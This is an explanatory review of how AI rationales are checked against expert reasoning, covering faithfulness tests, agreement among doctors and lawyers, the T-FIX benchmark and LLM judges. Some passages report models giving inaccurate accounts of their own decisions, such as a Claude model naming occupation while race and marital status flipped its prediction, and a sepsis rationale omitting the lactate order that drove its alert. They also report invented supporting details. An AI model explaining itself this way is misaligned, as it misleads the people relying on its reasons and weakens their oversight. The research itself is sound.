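A short rationale can't list everything that affected an output, and a doctor's notes don't either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues on similar grounds that written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. It is therefore better to ask whether an omission misleads the reader about how the system behaves than to treat every omission as a deception.

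Researchers can test a rationale by asking someone to predict the system's answer to a changed case, first without the rationale and then with it. If the rationale describes the system's behaviour well, the predictions should improve. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a version of this test in which an LLM judge makes the predictions.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports such improvements for explanations by GPT-3.5. On one set of changed questions, the judge predicted 44.5% of the answers correctly without the explanation and 58.6% with it. But the judge could decline to guess, and most of the gain came from guessing more often. When it did guess, its accuracy rose only from 73.3% to 76.8%. On another set, its accuracy when guessing fell from 60.4% to 58.7%.

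*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations do help people predict their behaviour, but it also gives a counterexample. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 a year and named occupation as the main reason. The researchers then changed the person from white and never married to Black and divorced, keeping the occupation the same. A reader of the explanation would have expected the same prediction, but the model reversed it.

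The rationale on the ward fails in the same way. It mentions the fever and the wound but omits the lactate order, so a doctor who reads it would expect no alert for a patient with normal temperature, pulse and breathing, even though a lactate order can trigger one. Omitting a fact that barely changed the risk, such as the patient's exact age, would have misled the doctor very little.

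## What counts as expert reasoning, and how far do experts agree?

Expert reasoning is harder to study than a model's output. Developers can delete a lactate order from a sepsis model's input and run the model again, but a doctor shown the changed case would remember the first version. Measuring expert alignment still requires some record of expert reasoning. Researchers usually score a system's rationale against a reference rationale, which is a set of reasons that experts wrote or approved.

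### Recording expert reasoning

To get a reference rationale for the woman on the surgical ward, the hospital could ask an experienced doctor to think aloud, saying whatever comes to mind while reading her record. According to *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations*, such reports are generally more reliable than later ones, because people may add, remove or alter steps in hindsight. But people can only report the thoughts they attend to, according to *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of how physicians diagnose. A doctor who recognises sepsis at a glance may have little to say. Talking could also change the reasoning, although a comprehensive review that the study cites found no evidence of this.

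The doctor could instead write down her reasons after deciding. Written reasons are tidier, but she may have partly reconstructed them. In *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency*, some trainee doctors explained earlier decisions with phrases such as "it is probably because I thought", which sounds more like guessing than remembering.

Highlighting relevant passages makes comparison easy, because software can count the words that an expert and a model both marked. However, a highlight doesn't show how the evidence supports the conclusion. Two doctors may both mark "red and tender", one because the wound looks like the source of the infection and the other because it looks too mild to explain the fever. Experts may also know the outcome in advance. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) told a lawyer that the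 court had found a human rights violation in each of ten cases, and asked the lawyer to highlight the facts that supported that finding. The lawyer might have reached a different verdict without knowing the court's decision.

Eye tracking records what an expert looks at, including things the expert wouldn't think to mention. Wang lists eye movements among the measures that can test claims about attention. However, eye movements can't show whether a reading worried or reassured a doctor.

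Experts can also write criteria that apply to a whole type of task, such as "names a likely source of infection". Researchers can reuse these criteria on many cases, but the criteria only describe what good reasoning should contain and don't show how anyone reasoned about a particular patient. People also have to agree on how to interpret them. Four legal experts worked through twelve pilot cases to write the guidelines for Namazov and colleagues' study, partly to settle what it means for a reason to "support" a conclusion.

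A panel can combine several experts' judgements by majority vote. Lopansri, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Physician agreement on the diagnosis of sepsis in the intensive care unit*, used three outside specialists to decide which of 249 patients had sepsis. Two matching votes decided a case, and a three-way split made it "indeterminate". Voting can correct one member's mistake, but it doesn't record the specialists' reasons, which may differ even when their votes match.

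### Do experts know what drove their decisions?

Most of these methods rely on experts to report their own reasons. Wang cites two classic reasons for caution. In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people may lack direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues secretly switched the outcomes of people's choices and found that people could fail to notice and still give convincing reasons for an option they had not chosen.

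Researchers can test doctors' self-knowledge much as developers test a model, by varying the facts over many cases and seeing which ones change the decision. Evans, Harries and colleagues did this for prescriptions of cholesterol-lowering drugs in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*. They varied 13 facts across 130 imaginary patients, estimated how much each fact affected a doctor's decisions, and compared the results with the policy the doctor described. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, found that family doctors tended to overrate certain facts. Their stated policies matched the information they chose to look at more closely than the information they used. Eye tracking could therefore overrate the same facts, since a doctor may look at a fact and sincerely cite it without having relied on it.

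In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from a set that included their colleagues'. They recognised their stated policies no better than the policies researchers had derived statistically from their decisions.

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested whether experts' explanations help a model imitate them. Nine experts had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. The researchers adjusted a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match each expert's scores. They gave it the expert's professional background alone, the background and the expert's stated criteria, or the background, the criteria and the expert's explanations of example scores. Adding the criteria to the background lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts,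 and so did adding both the criteria and the explanations.

The experts may have relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words. They may also have been rationalising, because they described their criteria after the original scoring. But the result doesn't prove that the explanations were wrong, since a small model might make poor use of long descriptions. When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, though the rest moved by one point. All the reported percentages are multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small.

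Wang draws on the psychological evidence to criticise the use of language models as accounts of human decisions. The paper distinguishes three claims: that a model can predict a decision, such as refusing a gamble; that it can generate a plausible rationale, such as fear of losses; and that it can explain the decision by identifying what actually shaped the choice. Wang argues that current evidence mostly supports the first two, because a system that predicted the refusal and then added a textbook reason could pass the usual tests. A better test would describe the same gamble in terms of gains instead of losses and check whether the person's choice changes as the explanation implies.

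A rationale can be faithful to a model without matching expert reasoning. For example, one that named the lactate order would be faithful to the ward's model, but it wouldn't explain how doctors diagnose sepsis.

### How far experts agree on decisions

In *Widely Available Large Language Models Are Not a Reliable Source* (Oudintsov, Bahlawane and colleagues, 2025), six surgeons from one Berlin department chose among five treatments for 40 invented patients with a first shoulder dislocation. All six agreed in only 15% of cases. The three specialists agreed with each other in 32.5% of cases, about as often as the three trainees (35%). The cases may exaggerate the disagreement, because the researchers assigned most patient characteristics at random before adjusting them for realism. The surgeons agreed more on the general approach. In 65% of cases, most specialists and most trainees favoured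 the same option: no operation, open surgery or keyhole surgery.

Raw percentages can mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. Researchers therefore often use kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when agreement is exactly what chance would produce. Suppose two doctors each diagnose sepsis in 10 of 100 patients, but never in the same patient. They agree only on the 80 patients whom neither diagnosed. Chance would produce agreement on about 82, so kappa is −0.11.

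Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, gave five written cases to 94 physicians, mostly intensive care specialists. The physicians' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.29, and it fell to 0.11 without the one case the researchers had designed to be unmistakable. The cases described each patient's whole hospital stay, so the disagreement was not just due to missing test results. Physicians who felt strongly confident about the definitions of sepsis agreed no better than the rest. The definitions have since changed, but doctors still have to judge whether the patient has an infection and whether it caused the organ damage.

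Agreement can be much higher when experts apply detailed rules. In *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, trained reviewers checked records against written sepsis criteria, and their agreement was 0.87 to 0.89 on a measure similar to kappa. This shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still identify the wrong patients.

Many disagreements also make little difference to the patient. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), pairs of oncologists answered questions about patients with a blood cancer and directly agreed on 65.2% of the questions. A senior specialist reviewed the disagreements and found that the two answers were interchangeable in 39.2% of them, that the difference was clinically insignificant in another 36.4%, and that it was clinically significant in only 8.4%.

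### How far experts agree on reasons

Two experts who reach the same decision may disagree about the evidence for it. In *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions*, raters agreed almost perfectly on whether intensive care patients were septic, scoring 0.94 on a measure similar to kappa. They agreed only slightly on whether to suspect an infection, although sepsis is by definition a response to one. A benchmark that recorded only their diagnoses would not show this disagreement.

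*From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023) compared the reasoning of two specialists in human rights law. The specialists read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, predicted the outcome of each alleged violation, and highlighted the facts that supported their prediction. Across 76 pairings of case and alleged violation, their agreement on the highlighted words (kappa) averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. Comparing individual words is a strict test, since two lawyers can rely on the same event but mark different sentences about it.

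Some of the disagreement came from how the researchers set the task. Kappa averaged 0.15 for the right to a fair trial and 0.26 for other rights. The fair-trial article has many parts, and the specialists didn't know which one the applicant had invoked. A more precise question might have produced more similar highlights.

The physicians in Rhee and colleagues' study also wrote down their reasons, which show where they disagreed. The researchers analysed 172 explanations for not diagnosing severe sepsis or septic shock. In 48.8%, the physician accepted that there was an infection but thought the organ damage was absent or too mild. In 22.1%, the physician saw both infection and organ damage but didn't think the infection had caused the damage, and in 18.6% the physician saw organ damage without infection. Only one explanation misstated the definition.

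Other disagreements reflect different views of what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. They had shared instructions and a 90-minute training session, but they agreed poorly on all eight scales. On the scale for how clearly a response stated the AI's limits, one psychiatrist gave high marks only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while another accepted a suggestion to seek professional help. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 out of 5 to 96% of the responses that the more lenient one gave a 4. More training might not have changed this, because both were applying their standards consistently.

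### What a score against experts can mean

Suppose two surgeons choose the same treatment in 60% of cases. A system that perfectly copied one surgeon would score only 60% against the other. Another system could also score 60% while making dangerous mistakes in the remaining cases, and we couldn't tell the two systems apart from the score alone.

Researchers should therefore report how well the experts agree with each other on the same cases, using the same measure. When Xu and colleagues compared the words that influenced six models with the lawyers' highlights, kappa was only about 0.09 to 0.12. That is far below a perfect 1, but about half the agreement between the two lawyers. Agreement between experts isn't a strict upper limit, because a system may match a panel's majority more often than the panel's members match each other, as the vote evens out individual slips. But *What Does It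 Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that 94% accuracy against experts' labels doesn't mean that the system is right about 94% of patients.

More complete and clearly worded cases can reduce some of the disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by physicians who checked AI answers to health questions against set criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of the items. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. But these problems with the cases explained only about 3% of the variation, so fixing them would probably leave most of the disagreement in place.

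### Consensus, several references or one expert's criteria

A consensus gives researchers a single reference, and discussion can make it more reliable. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), agreement between two medical experts rose by about 0.11 to 0.17 after they discussed their differences and refined the guidelines. A third doctor settled the remaining disputes. But the outcome can depend on the discussion. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), images with identical independent ratings could receive different final grades. Averaging causes another problem when experts hold different standards. Averaging the psychiatrists' ratings of 4 and 2 would give a 3, which represents neither rating.

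Researchers can instead keep several valid references. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) preserved two oncologists' separate verdicts and written reasons on 50 lung cancer cases. Suppose two doctors on the ward would treat an infection because of the wound, and a third would first look for a blood clot because of the rapid breathing. A system that gives the third doctor's reason fails if it has to match the majority but passes if it only has to match one expert. The more lenient rule is fair if the third doctor's view is reasonable, but it rewards an error if that doctor misread the record. Someone therefore has to separate valid alternatives from mistakes, as the senior specialist did in the myeloma study.

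When each expert chooses their own criteria, it is clear whose standard a system meets. Some of these criteria are also easy to check, such as the stricter psychiatrist's rule about identifying the AI. This approach suits a system built for one team, but Lin and colleagues' results suggest that experts may not score by the criteria they state and may change their minds within months. T-FIX, the benchmark for expert alignment, instead uses shared criteria developed with experts in each field.

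Consensus works best for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether the evening note mentions pus. When experts can reasonably choose different treatments, as with the shoulder patients, it is fairer to use several reference answers. In either case, researchers should publish each expert's answer and reasons, because nobody can recover them from the consensus alone.

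## How is a stated rationale scored against expert reasoning?

Researchers can measure how closely a system's rationale matches the reasons experts recorded for the same case. The simplest methods count shared words, while more elaborate ones split the rationale into claims and check each against expert-approved criteria. Someone always has to decide what counts as a match, and that decision can change a score considerably.

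### Overlap with the evidence that experts mark

Suppose a doctor marks five items in the record of the woman on the surgical ward as reasons to suspect sepsis: her temperature, pulse, breathing rate, recent operation and red wound. A system highlights her temperature, pulse, wound and age. Three of its four highlights match the doctor's, so its precision is 3/4, or 0.75. It found three of the doctor's five items, so its recall is 3/5, or 0.60. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

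$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

The score depends on the unit researchers count. If the doctor marks "red and tender" and the system marks "skin around her wound is red and tender", both have pointed to the same evidence. Counting words gives a recall of 1, a precision of 3/8 and an F1 of about 0.55, but F1 is 0 if only identical passages count as matches.

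Li and colleagues, who ran deletion tests on medical coding models, also measured how much three kinds of rationale overlapped with passages that a medically trained annotator had marked as evidence for particular diagnosis codes. The annotator marked 5,391 passages in 150 discharge summaries. Gemini 2 Flash, when asked to pick out supporting passages, reached a word-level F1 of 30.1%. Disease terms from an existing dataset that links terms to codes reached 6.3%, and the words with the most weight in the coding models' attention layers reached 3.1% to 5.0%.

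The attention rationales scored so low partly because of their length. They seem to have included the 200 highest-weighted word fragments for each code, whereas the annotator marked roughly 13. Even a selection that included all 13 would have had a precision of about 7% and an F1 of about 12%. The deletion tests also showed that words in a rationale with a low overlap score can still influence the model.

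Two human annotators also agreed only partly, which makes Gemini's 30.1% look better. A second annotator marked some of the codes in 13 of the summaries, and the two annotators' word-level F1 was 53.3%. The second annotator marked about 80% of the words the first had marked, but the first had marked only 44% of the second's, so they differed mainly because the second marked more words.

Overlap can also improve when a model learns an annotator's habits. Li and colleagues gave Gemini examples from five annotated summaries for each of five common codes. For high blood pressure, its word-level F1 rose from 27.0% to 53.8%. Phrases such as "HTN" and "essential hypertension" are unlikely to have taught Gemini any medicine, but they showed which kinds of phrase the annotator marked. For the long-term use of anticoagulants, the examples included aspirin and clopidogrel, which are antiplatelet drugs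 with their own codes. A model that copied this apparent mistake would have increased its overlap with the annotator.

### Ratings on a rubric

Overlap scores are little use for a written argument, which may make the expert's point in different words or draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. Researchers often score written arguments with a rubric instead, which lists the criteria and describes what earns each mark. Experts or an LLM judge can apply it.

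A finer scale isn't necessarily more informative. When Havaldar and colleagues developed T-FIX, they first had a language model rate, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, how well a claim matched an expert criterion. The researchers switched to three labels because the difference between a 0.4 and a 0.6 was unclear, the experts found the numbers hard to interpret, and the ratings changed from run to run.

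Netflix uses only pass/fail grades to check the short messages that tell viewers why it recommended a title, according to *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Each message must pass three criteria, which Netflix keeps confidential, and human raters who fail a message must write down why. Pass/fail grading suits a minimum standard, such as whether a rationale describes the right patient, but it can't separate an adequate rationale from an excellent one.

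An overall rating can hide large differences between criteria. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation*, studied models that rank short videos for a user and explain the ranking. They used Claude Opus 5 to compare explanations from two models for 100 users. Gemini 3.6 Flash received descriptions of the videos, while a smaller model that the researchers trained received only a code for each video. Gemini won the overall comparison for 97 users, but the smaller model gave the better argument for preferring one video over another for 50 users, and Gemini did so for none. Gemini described individual videos more accurately for 66 users, and the smaller model did so for none. The remaining comparisons on these two criteria were ties or inconsistent.

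The smaller model sometimes gave well-argued rationales based on made-up details. It justified one top choice by describing it as a summary of a novel whose title appeared nowhere in the user's history or the list of candidates. A rubric for medical rationales should likewise score the quality of the argument separately from the accuracy of the facts about the patient.

### Coverage of expert-written steps

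Experts can also write out their reasoning as a series of steps, so that a judge can check how many of them appear in a rationale. For the woman on the ward, a doctor might write four:

1. The abnormal readings could come from sepsis or from the operation.
2. The red, tender wound points to an infection.
3. An infection with these readings makes sepsis probable.
4. Probable sepsis calls for immediate antibiotics.

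A rationale that includes everything except the possible effects of the operation covers three of the four steps and scores 0.75.

MedThink-Bench (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025, *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*) contains 500 medical questions that need several steps of reasoning, drawn from ten public datasets. Ten medical experts agreed on a step-by-step rationale for each question. Twelve language models then answered the questions and explained their answers, and an LLM judge checked their reasoning against the experts' steps. Experts also scored the explanations, which let the researchers test the judge.

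With the expert steps, the judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on which model had written the explanations. Without the steps, the correlation was only 0.01 to 0.27. Five measures of text similarity, some based on shared words and some on similar meanings, did little better, at −0.17 to 0.45. The judge's scores were also much too high without the steps, averaging 0.82 to 0.91 across the models, while the experts' averaged 0.45 to 0.76. With the steps, the judge's averages were 0.48 to 0.77.

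A weak judge model is unreliable even when it has expert steps to compare explanations with. Zhou and colleagues had ten models score the same explanations, written by Llama 3.3 70B. Seven gave average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, but the three smallest gave averages from 0.70 to 0.89. Large judges still save a lot of time, as one took about five hours to do work that took the human experts about 62.

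MedGemma-27B, a fairly small medical model, had the highest reasoning score, 0.77, but answered only 38% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 69%, but a lower reasoning score. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model can reach a wrong answer after partly correct reasoning, or a right answer after flawed reasoning. The models' training data might also have included some of the published questions and answers, which would raise their accuracy without improving their explanations.

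The length of the explanations may also have affected the scores. If a judge mainly gives credit for the expert steps it finds, a model that discusses every possibility will get more credit. OpenAI doesn't show users o3's full reasoning, so o3's explanations may have left out steps the model took. All twelve models are now old, and the comparison of scoring methods is more useful than the ranking.

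### How T-FIX scores a rationale claim by claim

Steps that experts write for one patient can't be reused for the next. In T-FIX, experts instead approve a set of criteria for a whole task, and a language model applies them to each new explanation. The sepsis task has nine criteria, including an age of 65 or over, high lactate, low blood pressure, a high early warning score, and at least two of four signs of inflammation: an abnormal temperature, a pulse above 90, rapid breathing and an abnormal white cell count.

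An evaluator model, normally GPT-5 mini, first splits the explanation into claims that each state one fact. It merges restatements, so repeating a point earns nothing extra. It then removes any claim that the case record doesn't support or that doesn't help explain the prediction. On average, about 77% of claims remain. The removed claims still count towards the total with a score of 0, so invented evidence lowers the result.

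For each criterion, the evaluator gathers the remaining claims that relate to it and gives the group one of three labels. "Complete" (1 point) means the claims are specific and fully capture the criterion. "Partial" (0.5 points) means they are vague or lack important details. "None" (0 points) means they are unrelated to the criterion, misinterpret it or contradict it. Havaldar and colleagues originally scored each claim separately, but their experts objected that some criteria need several facts. For example, a fever alone doesn't meet the inflammation criterion, but a fever and a fast pulse together do.

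Each claim takes the highest score among its groups, or 0 if it belongs to none. The T-FIX score is the average over all the claims:

$$\text{T-FIX score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of claims in the explanation, including the removed ones, and $a_i$ is the score of claim $i$. Suppose a rationale for the woman on the ward makes five claims:

| Claim | How the evaluator would probably treat it | Score |
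|---|---|---|
| Her temperature is 38.6 °C. | Together with the pulse, it meets the inflammation criterion. | 1 |
| Her pulse is 112. | It belongs to the same group as the temperature. | 1 |
| Her age puts her at risk. | It relates to the age criterion but omits the threshold of 65. | 0.5 |
| The skin around her wound is red and tender. | It is true, but no criterion concerns the source of an infection. | 0 |
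| The wound is leaking pus. | The record doesn't mention pus, so the evaluator removes the claim. | 0 |

The scores add up to 2.5, and dividing by five gives 0.5. The claim about the pulse might also partly match another criterion, the ratio of pulse to blood pressure, but it would still score 1 because a weaker match can't reduce a claim's score.

The red wound is the best clue to the source of the infection, yet it scores no higher than the invented pus. Leaving out the wound would raise the rationale's score to 2.5/4, or 0.625, and a rationale that gave only the temperature and pulse would score 1. Like precision, T-FIX penalises irrelevant claims but not omissions. Step coverage is more like recall and tends to reward long rationales. Researchers who report both can see whether a system gained on one by losing on the other.

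### What T-FIX found

Havaldar and colleagues tested six models available in January 2026 on seven tasks, with 100 cases per task. They prompted each model in four ways, which gave 24 average scores per task.

| Field | Task | Lowest and highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmology | Estimating properties of the universe from maps of matter | 0.63–0.91 |
| Cosmology | Classifying supernovae and other objects | 0.54–0.89 |
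| Psychology | Rating politeness | 0.64–0.90 |
| Psychology | Identifying emotions | 0.66–0.92 |
| Medicine | Finding safe places to cut in gallbladder surgery | 0.51–0.77 |
| Medicine | Predicting cardiac arrest | 0.22–0.68 |
| Medicine | Predicting sepsis | 0.30–0.56 |

Only one of the 24 sepsis averages was above 0.55. Asking the models to reason step by step, question themselves or divide the problem into smaller ones did not consistently help on any of the tasks.

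Havaldar and colleagues attribute the low medical scores to the difficulty of clinical reasoning, which has to combine several findings. The scoring method may also have lowered the sepsis scores. Half of the 100 patients were not at high risk, and a good explanation of a low risk would cite normal readings. But all nine criteria describe reasons to suspect sepsis, and a claim that contradicts a criterion gets 0. A correct statement that a patient's lactate was normal would therefore earn no credit.

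T-FIX scores were not consistently linked to accuracy. On the supernova task, GPT-5 mini's explanations scored 0.89, but it classified only 19% of the objects correctly. Most correlations within individual tasks were weak or statistically insignificant. The study had an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 but only a 17% chance of detecting one of 0.1, so a weak link remains possible. The study also provides little evidence about systems that perform well. The models' accuracy on sepsis ranged from 32% to 68%, and guessing would have given about 50%.

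### How much do the T-FIX criteria depend on experts?

OpenAI's o3 searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria for each of the seven T-FIX tasks. Ten experts (five in medicine, three in cosmology and two in psychology) then removed, added and revised criteria, leaving about 90% of the drafted ones unchanged.

The drafts may have been good, but a reader editing a list can also approve every item without noticing what is missing. The sepsis list resembles a summary of published warning scores. A doctor writing the list from scratch might have included the source of the infection.

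One of the nine sepsis criteria counts an early order for antibiotics or blood cultures as evidence of sepsis, because the order shows that a clinician suspects an infection. A rationale could therefore get full marks for citing the staff's own suspicion, which was the problem with the lactate order on the ward. The criterion also overlaps with the researchers' definition of the outcome, because they labelled patients as high-risk only if, among other conditions, staff had taken a blood culture or given antibiotics for at least two hours.

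Users can replace the criteria, so a hospital could add one about the source of an infection and rescore its rationales. However, the instructions for extending T-FIX to a new field make expert review optional. Without that review, the score would measure agreement with a language model's summary of the literature.

Havaldar and colleagues also checked the evaluator's work on 35 explanations. With half credit for borderline results, they rated it 94% accurate at splitting explanations into claims, 87% at filtering and grouping those claims, and 92% at assigning labels. The experts had trained the annotators, who were PhD students in machine learning and co-wrote the paper. The annotators agreed well on the splitting (kappa of 0.72) but only moderately on the other two stages (kappas of about 0.40). Sepsis had the lowest agreement of the seven tasks, at 0.35.

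The experts reviewed another 10 to 20 examples for each task and largely agreed with the labels, although the medical tasks needed extra rounds of revision first. They also found some errors. In one supernova explanation, the evaluator gave full marks for a decline in brightness that the experts considered typical of many short-lived events. For sepsis, the experts said that the evaluator sometimes judged claims separately when it should have combined them, and that doctors reason more flexibly than fixed scoring systems allow.

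### Checking an LLM judge

Changing the judge can change which system ranks first. On gallbladder surgery, GPT-5.2's explanations ranked last of the six models when GPT-5 mini was the judge, second with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and first with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the maps of matter, all three judges ranked the two Claude models last, but Claude Opus 4.5's score still ranged from 0.47 to 0.77, so scores from different judges are not directly comparable.

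Judges are usually tested on how often their verdicts match those of experts. This test doesn't detect when a judge rejects a bad rationale for the wrong reason. Suppose a doctor rejects the sepsis rationale because it misstates the guideline, and the judge rejects it for being too short. Their verdicts match, but developers who acted on the judge's reason would make the rationale longer and leave the error in place.

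Kong and colleagues therefore measure agreement on reasons as well. Suppose human raters reject 100 explanations. If the judge also rejects 90 of them but gives the same reason as the raters for only 70, it agrees with 90% of the rejections and 70% of the reasons. This matters at Netflix because the model that wrote the message then revises it, using the judge's reason as an instruction.

Kong and colleagues use a second language model, which they call a meta-judge, to compare many pairs of reasons. They tested it on 300 messages that both the judge and a human rater had rejected. In 98.6% of cases, the meta-judge and trained people made the same decision about whether the two reasons agreed. This figure measures how well the meta-judge compares reasons, not how often the judge itself was right.

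Disagreements about reasons also helped improve the judge. The researchers had a language model rewrite the rubric using examples of the judge's mistakes. In one version the examples were only wrong verdicts, and in the other they also included right verdicts with wrong reasons. Including the reasons helped the judge catch more bad messages on two of the three criteria, although on one of these it also rejected more good ones. The judge was already close to its best on the third. Because the messages change over time, human raters check about 300 new ones each week during Netflix's tests to see whether the judge still agrees with the raters.

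Testers can also damage a rationale on purpose and check whether the judge's verdict changes. Tang and colleagues did this with Gemini's explanations for three of their 100 users. They swapped the numbers of two videos, which made the descriptions false without changing the length or style. In other versions, they replaced the whole explanation with another user's or cut it down to the reasons for the top choice. In all eight cases where the damage should have stopped the explanation from winning on some aspect, it did. In three of the four cases where the damage should not have affected an aspect, the verdict stayed the same, and in the fourth the judge became inconsistent.

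They ran two further checks on all 100 users. They showed the judge each pair of explanations in both orders and counted a win only if the judge chose the same explanation both times. In 500 comparisons, the winner reversed only once, though the verdict changed between a win and a tie in 84 others. They also counted how many of the top ten videos each explanation named. The counts differed for 98 users, and the judge correctly identified the explanation with better coverage for all of them. For the other two, the counts were equal, but the judge still chose Gemini's explanation.

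The damage in this test was fairly obvious, and the test included only three users. A judge that detects an explanation meant for someone else could still miss a small error that matters to a patient. For the sepsis rationale, testers could change "probable" to "possible" in the guideline statement or replace the temperature with a normal one. They should also reword some sentences without changing their meaning, because a judge that lowers the score for any edit would otherwise pass without distinguishing errors from harmless changes. Doctors would have to choose the edits, since someone without medical training might not know which changes matter.

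## What does agreement or disagreement with experts show about a system?

A rationale can score well on agreement with expert reasoning and still accompany a wrong answer. T-FIX scores, for example, had no consistent link with accuracy. To interpret agreement with experts, researchers need to know both whether the recommendation was right and whether experts accept the reasons for it.

### Four combinations

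Suppose later tests settle whether the woman on the surgical ward had sepsis, and a panel of doctors who haven't seen the results judges the system's reasons.

| | Experts accept the reasons | Experts reject the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation right** | The system may have used sound evidence, or it may have written sound reasons for an answer it reached another way. | The system may have guessed or used a shortcut, or it may have found something the experts don't know. |
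| **Recommendation wrong** | The evidence may have pointed the wrong way, or a convincing rationale may be hiding a fault. | The rationale reveals that something is wrong, and the doctor has a chance to catch the error. |

One case can't show which explanation applies. If the woman had sepsis, the alert would belong in the top left cell, even though the lactate order triggered it and the rationale cited the fever and the wound instead.

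Expert agreement over many cases is more useful than agreement on a single case. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right, and experts accept the reasons for 72 of those. If they also accept the reasons for 18 of the 20 wrong ones, 80% of the recommendations with accepted reasons are right, the same share as in the full set. If they accept the reasons for only 6 of the wrong ones, the share rises to 92%, so the experts' judgments help identify which recommendations are right. Researchers can calculate this only if experts also rate the reasons for wrong recommendations.

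### Right answers with flawed reasons

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, on 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer. It got 81.6% right, while physicians working from memory got 77.8%, a difference that chance could explain.

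Nine physicians, one for each specialty, checked the image description, medical knowledge and reasoning in every response against the journal's official explanation. At least one of these three parts was flawed in 35.5% of the correct answers. The image description was flawed in 27.2%, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%.

In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, had the same cause. In another, it chose the right answer but gave no sound reason to rule out a condition that affects the pupils similarly but has a very different cause. The second flaw is more worrying because it could lead to a wrong diagnosis in the next patient.

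The 35.5% also depends on who did the checking. Physicians who had answered more of the questions correctly tended to find more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across the nine specialties. A less knowledgeable expert may accept reasons that a better one would reject, so the true rate could be higher. But nobody checked the physicians' own reasons the same way, and doctors who choose the right answer may also misdescribe an image fairly often.

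No one seems to have published an exact repeat of the study with a current model. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) comes closest. GPT-5 mini split models' explanations into single steps, and GPT-5 judged each one. Most errors came from misreading images, including about 69% of those in steps critical to the diagnosis. Errors of reasoning and medical knowledge were more prominent when the final answer was wrong. This paper assessed single steps, whereas Jin and colleagues counted whole answers, so the error rates can be very different. For example, if 85% of steps were correct, each explanation had five steps and errors were independent, more than half of the explanations would contain an error.

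There is some evidence that image reading has improved. According to *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, a 2023 version of GPT-4 made so many basic errors that radiologists rated its answers lower when it was given the images. Gemini 3 Pro's descriptions of image findings received few poor ratings.

Models gave flawed reasons for right answers in other tests too. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) cites a study in which a model diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis with 95% accuracy, although experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its written reasoning. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested four fairly small open models on Spain's entrance exam for specialist training. In 13% to 38% of their correct answers, depending on the model, they rejected another option for a wrong reason. The LLM used to judge the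 reasons sometimes misread those about negatively worded options, which inflated these rates. The models' confidence was no lower when their reasons were wrong, so displaying it would not have warned a reader.

A flawed reason can also reveal a fault in the test. In a manual audit, *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) found that some models described features that weren't in the image, and some chose the right answer without being given the image, which they must have inferred from the wording of the question, the options or general associations. A doctor with a real patient has no list of options, so a high exam score that depends partly on these cues may not mean the model would do well on the ward.

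### Accepted reasons without sound logic

Experts may also approve of an explanation without noticing that the system didn't use the facts it cites. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied this risk in industrial maintenance in *DiagnosticIQ*. They turned 118 rules that engineers had written for equipment such as boilers and chillers into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. Each rule links sensor readings, such as a temperature above 80°F, to things a technician should check.

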